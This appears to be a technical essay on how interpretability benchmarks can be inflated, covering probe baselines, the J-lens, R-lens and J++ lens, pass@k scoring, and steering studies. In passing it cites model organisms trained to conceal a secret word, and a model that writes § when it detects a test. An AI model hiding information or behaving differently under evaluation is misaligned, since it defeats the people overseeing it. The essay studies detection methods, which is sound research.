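A text-only baseline, such as the word-count classifier that Noël trained on the Situational Awareness prompts, uses no activations. That classifier's AUROC was 0.993 and fell to 0.515 when the labels were shuffled, so the high score wasn't just overfitting. Surface features are enough to separate these prompts.

That doesn't show that the probe uses the surface features. The classifier, unlike the probe, was trained on this dataset's labels. Two methods can also agree because both are right, just as a person who recognises spam by its sender will often agree with one who recognises it by its spelling. And since a model computes its activations from the text, any information in them was available from the text in some form. To find out what the probe uses, a researcher needs prompts on which the surface features are uninformative or misleading.

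Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a measure. Let the floor be the score of a simple text classifier and the ceiling the best score that the full input allows. The share of the available improvement that a probe achieves is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied it to the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark. In their datasets of statements comparing two numbers, a classifier using text fragments reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there shows little. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97% on the same transfer. With a ceiling of 100%, U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94. Vocabulary that correlates with truth in the number statements can't explain the probes' accuracy on the translations.

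Earlier researchers reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the words were enough to identify them. The model may well represent the user's age, but we can't tell from these conversations.

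A probe can score below the baseline even when the model represents what the researcher is looking for. Othello-GPT is a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74% accuracy, while Garg's baseline, which knew who had placed each disc but ignored the flips, reached 80%. When other researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with 81% for the baseline. The activations represented the state of the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

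## How can one direction inflate a benchmark score?

A benchmark reduces many results to one number, and a single direction can raise that number without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some benchmarks score an interpretability method, for example by counting how often a lens shows a concept the model needed for its answer. A lens can score higher on such a benchmark just by favouring certain tokens. Other benchmarks score the model itself, for example on mathematics problems before and after researchers change its activations. The model's score can rise just because it answers in a different language.

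### How a lens earns its score

The usual score for a lens is pass@k. A researcher writes prompts that should make the model represent a concept it hasn't yet written, applies the lens at a chosen token, and counts how often the concept's token is among the lens's top k tokens. The R-lens, a variant of the J-lens, was introduced in August 2026 with pass@10 scores on five categories of prompt.

| Category | Example | Expected token |
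|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | "Mars" |
| Multilingual | A Spanish request for the opposite of "grande" | "small" |
| Association | A woman can't go shopping without strangers filming her | "fame" |
| Typo | A sentence containing "resturant" | "restaurant" |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | "dog" |

The benchmark score is an average over all layers and categories, which rewards a lens for showing a concept early. Suppose one lens has "Mars" in its top ten from layer 20 to layer 64, and another does from layer 4 to layer 64. The first scores 0.70 on that prompt and the second scores 0.95, although both show the concept.

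The score doesn't count false alarms, so a lens with "Mars" in its top ten for every text would get full marks on the planet question. A token's rank also depends on its competitors. Suppose "small" ranks 30th on the Spanish prompt, and 25 of the tokens above it aren't English words. A lens that favours English enough to lift "small" above those 25 would rank it fifth, which counts as a success, but the lens would be no better at distinguishing "small" from other English words.

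Every expected token in the table is English, so a preference for English could raise the score in all five categories. This preference should matter most in the multilingual category, where the text makes tokens of another language more likely.

### What the R-lens changes

Researchers fit a J-lens by working backwards from the final layer and multiplying the derivatives of each layer. The R-lens team suspected that errors build up over this long chain and make the J-lens unreliable in early layers. They kept the procedure but replaced three of the derivatives with simpler rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

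Two of the rules concern the feed-forward networks. These contain a function that multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z, and the R-lens treats that factor as a constant. The networks also multiply two branches together. If the branches have the values 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each branch's value by the output's derivative with respect to that branch and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The R-lens halves both terms so that they add up to the output.

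The remaining rule is more relevant to dominant directions. Before each part of a layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. In the simplest version, it divides the activation h by its length |h|. If h = (10, 1), raising the first coordinate by 0.1 changes the first rescaled coordinate by only 0.0001, because |h| grows by almost the same proportion. The R-lens treats |h| as a constant, so it gives a change of 0.01, a hundred times as much. Raising the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the second rescaled coordinate by about 0.01 in both the exact calculation and the R-lens.

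The ordinary derivative therefore suppresses the direction in which an activation is already large, and the R-lens restores that direction. If most activations share a large component that favours English, an R-lens might keep more of that component than a J-lens. This still has to be tested, because each layer also passes its input on unchanged, and the rule doesn't affect that path.

### How strong is the evidence for the R-lens?

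The R-lens scored higher than the J-lens on every model the team tested except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a design that sends each token through a few of many subnetworks). The gain grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

At the word "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens showed it at layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens also returned far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers.

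The documentation of the released lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, gives reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The team fitted each lens on 25 prompts, compared with a thousand for Anthropic's original J-lens. If the R-lens is just less sensitive to noise, a J-lens fitted on more text might close part of the gap. For two of the three mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team also tried several sets of rules and released the R-lens with the best readouts, but did no comparable search for the J-lens. Searching doesn't guarantee a gain, however, since the R-lens had no advantage on the other of these two models, the smallest mixture-of-experts model.

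An ablation experiment gives better evidence that the R-lens finds something the model uses. On 30 multihop questions, the team removed the lens vector of the intermediate concept (such as "Mars") from the activations and sampled eight answers per question before and after. Removing the R-lens vector reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens vector on nearly all models. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the team ablated only the first half of the layers.

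A preference for English words wouldn't by itself produce this result. But if R-lens vectors contain more of a component that all activations share, removing any of them could do more damage. The team doesn't report removing the vector of an unrelated word such as "guitar", which would show how much of the loss is specific to the concept. All the questions were multihop, so the result doesn't explain gains in the multilingual category.

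### The J++ lens

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens, which combines the R-lens rules with two further changes. The first concerns averaging. A J-lens gives every position in the fitting texts equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian J_c to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights a_c:

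J++ = Σ a_c J_c.

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers can use it exactly like a J-lens. The second change is a filter that deletes spurious tokens from the readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens shows intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but Anthropic asks readers to treat the collection of updates that includes this result as preliminary.

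Filtering can raise pass@10 without any change to the matrix. If the expected token ranks 14th and the filter deletes five of the tokens above it, the expected token moves to ninth and counts as a success. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to all three lenses. But a filter can delete only tokens that someone has identified as spurious, so it would not remove the effect of a component that favours thousands of ordinary English words.

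Discarding clusters could even strengthen such a component. Activations often cluster by language, so removing a cluster may remove most of the fitting text in one language. He, Shen and colleagues fitted lenses to English and Chinese text and showed how much the language of the fitting text can change the tokens a lens returns.

The R-lens team plotted the results for each category separately, which would show if the gain was confined to one of them. But neither the team nor Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in their summary, report a test of whether the gain comes from a direction specific to language or to evaluations.

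### A lens that won with filler tokens

A replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 shows how one lens can outscore another without conveying any content. The experimenter applied the J-lens and the logit lens to 60 prompts and, at each layer, found the median rank that each lens gave to the token the model went on to predict. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave that token a better median rank at all 11 layers.

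The experimenter then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix and set the rest to zero. This sparse lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But its top five tokens were always generic ones such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

Filler scores well on this measure because models often predict common tokens. A good median also requires good ranks on only slightly more than half the prompts. If the correct token is among the 20 most common on 31 of the 60 prompts, a lens that always lists those 20 tokens first gets a median rank of 20 or better, regardless of its ranks on the other 29.

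The ordinary lenses also relied on token frequency. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed number to each token's score, and this number had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still beat the J-lens at every layer. Frequency therefore inflated both scores but did not change which lens scored better, whereas it produced the sparse lens's win.

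The replication is weak evidence about the J-lens in current models. GPT-2 medium, the larger of the two models, has 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication also tested next-token prediction, while the R-lens benchmark tests for concepts that the model may never write.

Fitting the J-lens without the first 32 positions, rather than with all of them, improved its average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The R-lens team left out only four positions when fitting both of its lenses, whereas Anthropic's reference code leaves out 16. If early positions also distort a J-lens more than an R-lens in large models, leaving out more of them would have raised the J-lens scores in that comparison.

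### Splitting a gain by category

Suppose a new lens raises mean pass@10 by 0.10 across five categories, with nearly all of the gain in one category. The mean would be the same if every category had improved by 0.10.

| | Gain | Gain with the English component removed from both lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Each of the other four | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.024 |

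The multilingual category contributes 0.40 / 5 = 0.08 to the original mean of 0.10, or four fifths of it. Removing the English component lowers the mean to (0.02 + 4 × 0.025) / 5 = 0.024, so about three quarters of the gain depended on that component.

A researcher can estimate that component by taking the difference of means between the lens's vectors for a list of English words and those for their translations. Most of the content cancels because the two lists have the same meanings. She then orthogonalises every token vector against this difference, so that no activation gives these English words a higher average score than their translations. She must do this for both lenses, since removing the component only from the new one would put it at a disadvantage.

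A gain can disappear even if it was a real improvement, so she should report the scores as well as the differences. Here are two invented results for the multilingual category.

| Pass@10, multilingual | Old lens | New lens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| After removal, first case | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| After removal, second case | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the new lens loses its advantage once it stops favouring English, so its higher score came from the language of its tokens. In the second, the old lens's score rises to match the new lens's. The old lens's readout already contained the right concepts, but tokens in the prompt's language ranked above them. The new lens fixed that problem, which helps anyone who wants to read concepts directly from the list, but it does not detect more concepts.

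A researcher can check this result by changing what counts as correct, which doesn't require estimating a direction. If "pequeño" and its equivalents in other languages count as well as "small", a lens no longer scores higher just by translating into English. A lens that still scores higher is better at showing the concept.

A constant-token baseline addresses the filler problem. The researcher takes the ten tokens that appear most often in the lens's top ten on unrelated texts and scores that fixed list on the benchmark. Alternatively, she can look for each expected token in the readouts for other prompts, such as "Mars" when the prompt is about sushi. A lens that ignores its input scores the same whether the prompts are shuffled or correct. These baselines wouldn't detect a preference for English, because "small" still needs support from the text to reach the top ten. A lens benchmark should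 therefore report the gain in each category, the scores and gains after removal, and a constant-token baseline.

### Test models that are too easy to read

The models used in a benchmark can also inflate a method's score. Researchers often check whether an interpretability method reveals the property they trained into a model organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this kind of training leaves a nearly constant trace in the activations, even on text unrelated to the property.

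The researchers studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained to treat false claims about baking as true, for example, and others to give bad medical advice or conceal a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into tokens and used them to steer the model. They called the combination the Activation Difference Lens.

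An AI agent received the results and had to work out what the model had learned in training. A grader scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified the broad topic.

| Share of test models | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no conversation with the models | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| No lens results, 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

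The trace is real information about the training, so the lens isn't wrong, but the score overstates how well the method would work on a model with ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace in their tests of chat training, which covers many subjects.

They suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the trained model's projection on the trace direction with the original model's. The trained model's predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 and got slightly worse for Gemma3 1B, but no more than in the control condition.

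As control directions, the researchers used differences between a model's activations at two random positions in chat data. Replacing the projections on these directions mostly had an effect close to zero.

Minder and colleagues then mixed ordinary text into the training data. With 40,000 training documents, adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace considerably. Adding 40,000 reduced it enough that the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had already fallen to the baseline with 4,000 texts, also learned the false facts less well. The other two models had the same problem to a lesser degree. A lower detection score can therefore mean that the model acquired the property less strongly, so a benchmark should report how strongly each model acquired it.

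A constant trace doesn't inflate every benchmark based on such models. Donnelly and colleagues, whose model writes § when it detects a test, scored methods on predicting which prompts would produce the §. A component that is the same for every prompt can't help with that prediction, and could only reveal that the training data was related to evaluations.

### When the model's own score rises

When researchers change a model's activations and its benchmark score rises, the model may not have become better at the task. Suppose p_l is the share of answers that the model writes in language l, e_l is the share of those that the scoring program can read, and c_l is the share of readable answers that are correct. If an unreadable answer counts as wrong, the score is

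A = Σ p_l e_l c_l.

Only an increase in c_l means better answers, and a change to any of the three can raise A.

In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a single direction changing p_l. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions in English and wanted answers in German, Spanish or Chinese, so they steered the model along a direction specific to the target language, taken from a sparse autoencoder. The results for Chinese were as follows.

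| Method | Answers in Chinese | Overall accuracy | Accuracy among Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 20% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Steering | 82% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Both | 96% | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Steering more than tripled the overall accuracy, but the Chinese answers didn't become more accurate. The overall accuracy is close to the share of answers in Chinese multiplied by the accuracy of those answers (0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13 for the plain instruction), so an answer in the wrong language evidently counted as a failure. The accuracy of the Chinese answers fell from 0.65 to 0.58, but this is weak evidence that they got worse, because only 20 of the 100 answers to the plain instruction were in Chinese. With that instruction, the model may also have answered in Chinese mainly when the question was easy.

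That gain is legitimate if the task is to answer in Chinese, but it would be misleading as evidence that the direction improves the model's knowledge.

### Does removing language improve reasoning?

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *When Less Language is More* that language-specific components interfere with reasoning. They estimated a language subspace from translated mathematics problems and weakened it while ten open models answered questions in up to 11 languages. Every model's average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points on MGSM (school mathematics), 1.0 to 5.9 on XWinograd (common-sense questions about pronouns), and 0.5 to 4.0 on a translated version of MMLU.

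The way Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention makes the improvement less surprising. They searched for the best results by removing between 0% and 40% of the language component in the middle layers and adding up to 40% back in the later layers. They don't describe using a separate set of questions for this search. Since the range includes making no change, the best setting should almost never score below the unmodified model. If nine settings had no real effect and their average scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them would still gain about 1.5 points on average.

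Chance variation isn't negligible here. The unmodified Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.6% in Japanese in one of the study's comparisons and 56.0% in another. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues say their method beats, is even less reliable. All 11 accuracies for the fine-tuned model are multiples of 10%, which suggests they come from far fewer than the 250 problems in the benchmark.

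The study's better evidence is that accuracy tended to rise as the researchers removed more of the language component and to fall as they added more. Picking the best setting wouldn't produce that pattern. But the study didn't test random directions as a control, and adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model.

Some of the rise might come from a switch in language, because the models answered in English more often as removal got stronger. Across the removal strengths that Zhao and colleagues tested on QwQ-32B, Thai accuracy rose by more than 10 points while the share of answers in Thai fell from 0.9 to below 0.4. A model that reasons better in English would gain from this switch even if its reasoning in Thai stayed the same.

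This explanation fits the main results less well, because there the researchers strengthened the language component in later layers to preserve the output language. On MGSM, the share of answers in the language of the question stayed the same or rose for nine of the ten models. QwQ-32B's accuracy in Thai went from 89.2% to 88.8%, but its average over all languages rose by 1.3 points. The models could have reasoned in English and answered in the original language, and a single figure for output language might not show this.

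English questions provide another check, since a model can't gain on them by switching to English. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the English part of XWinograd rose from 73.0% to 78.0%, nearly as much as its average over five languages did. Zhao and colleagues could reply that English also has a language component and that weakening it helps. A general effect of disturbing the activations, or of choosing the best setting, would produce the same gain.

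The scoring program could also inflate the score. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems with and without the intervention, but the program can read 90% of its answers without the intervention and 97% with it. Measured accuracy rises from 63% to 68%, although the model solves no more problems. Zhao and colleagues don't describe how they extracted answers. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, but DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 16.5% in Swahili, probably because some of its answers didn't contain a readable choice. The score was the same after the intervention, so better extraction didn't raise it in Swahili, but it could have raised scores in other languages.

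Separate controls can distinguish these explanations.

| Possible reason for the gain | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in English more often | Tell the unmodified model to reason in English | The instruction alone gives the same gain |
| The program reads more answers | Count unreadable answers and have people score a sample | The gain disappears when people do the scoring |
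| Choosing the best setting | Choose the strength on one set of questions and test it on another | The gain disappears on the new questions |
| Any similar disturbance helps | Remove the same number of other directions with similar variance | The other directions give the same gain |
| Language interferes with reasoning | Apply all of these controls and fix the language of both reasoning and answer | The gain remains and is specific to the language directions |

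A researcher could hold the language constant by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in Thai and keeping only the questions on which it continues in Thai both with and without the intervention. If the two conditions used different questions, an intervention that pushes the model into English on hard questions would make its remaining Thai answers look more accurate.
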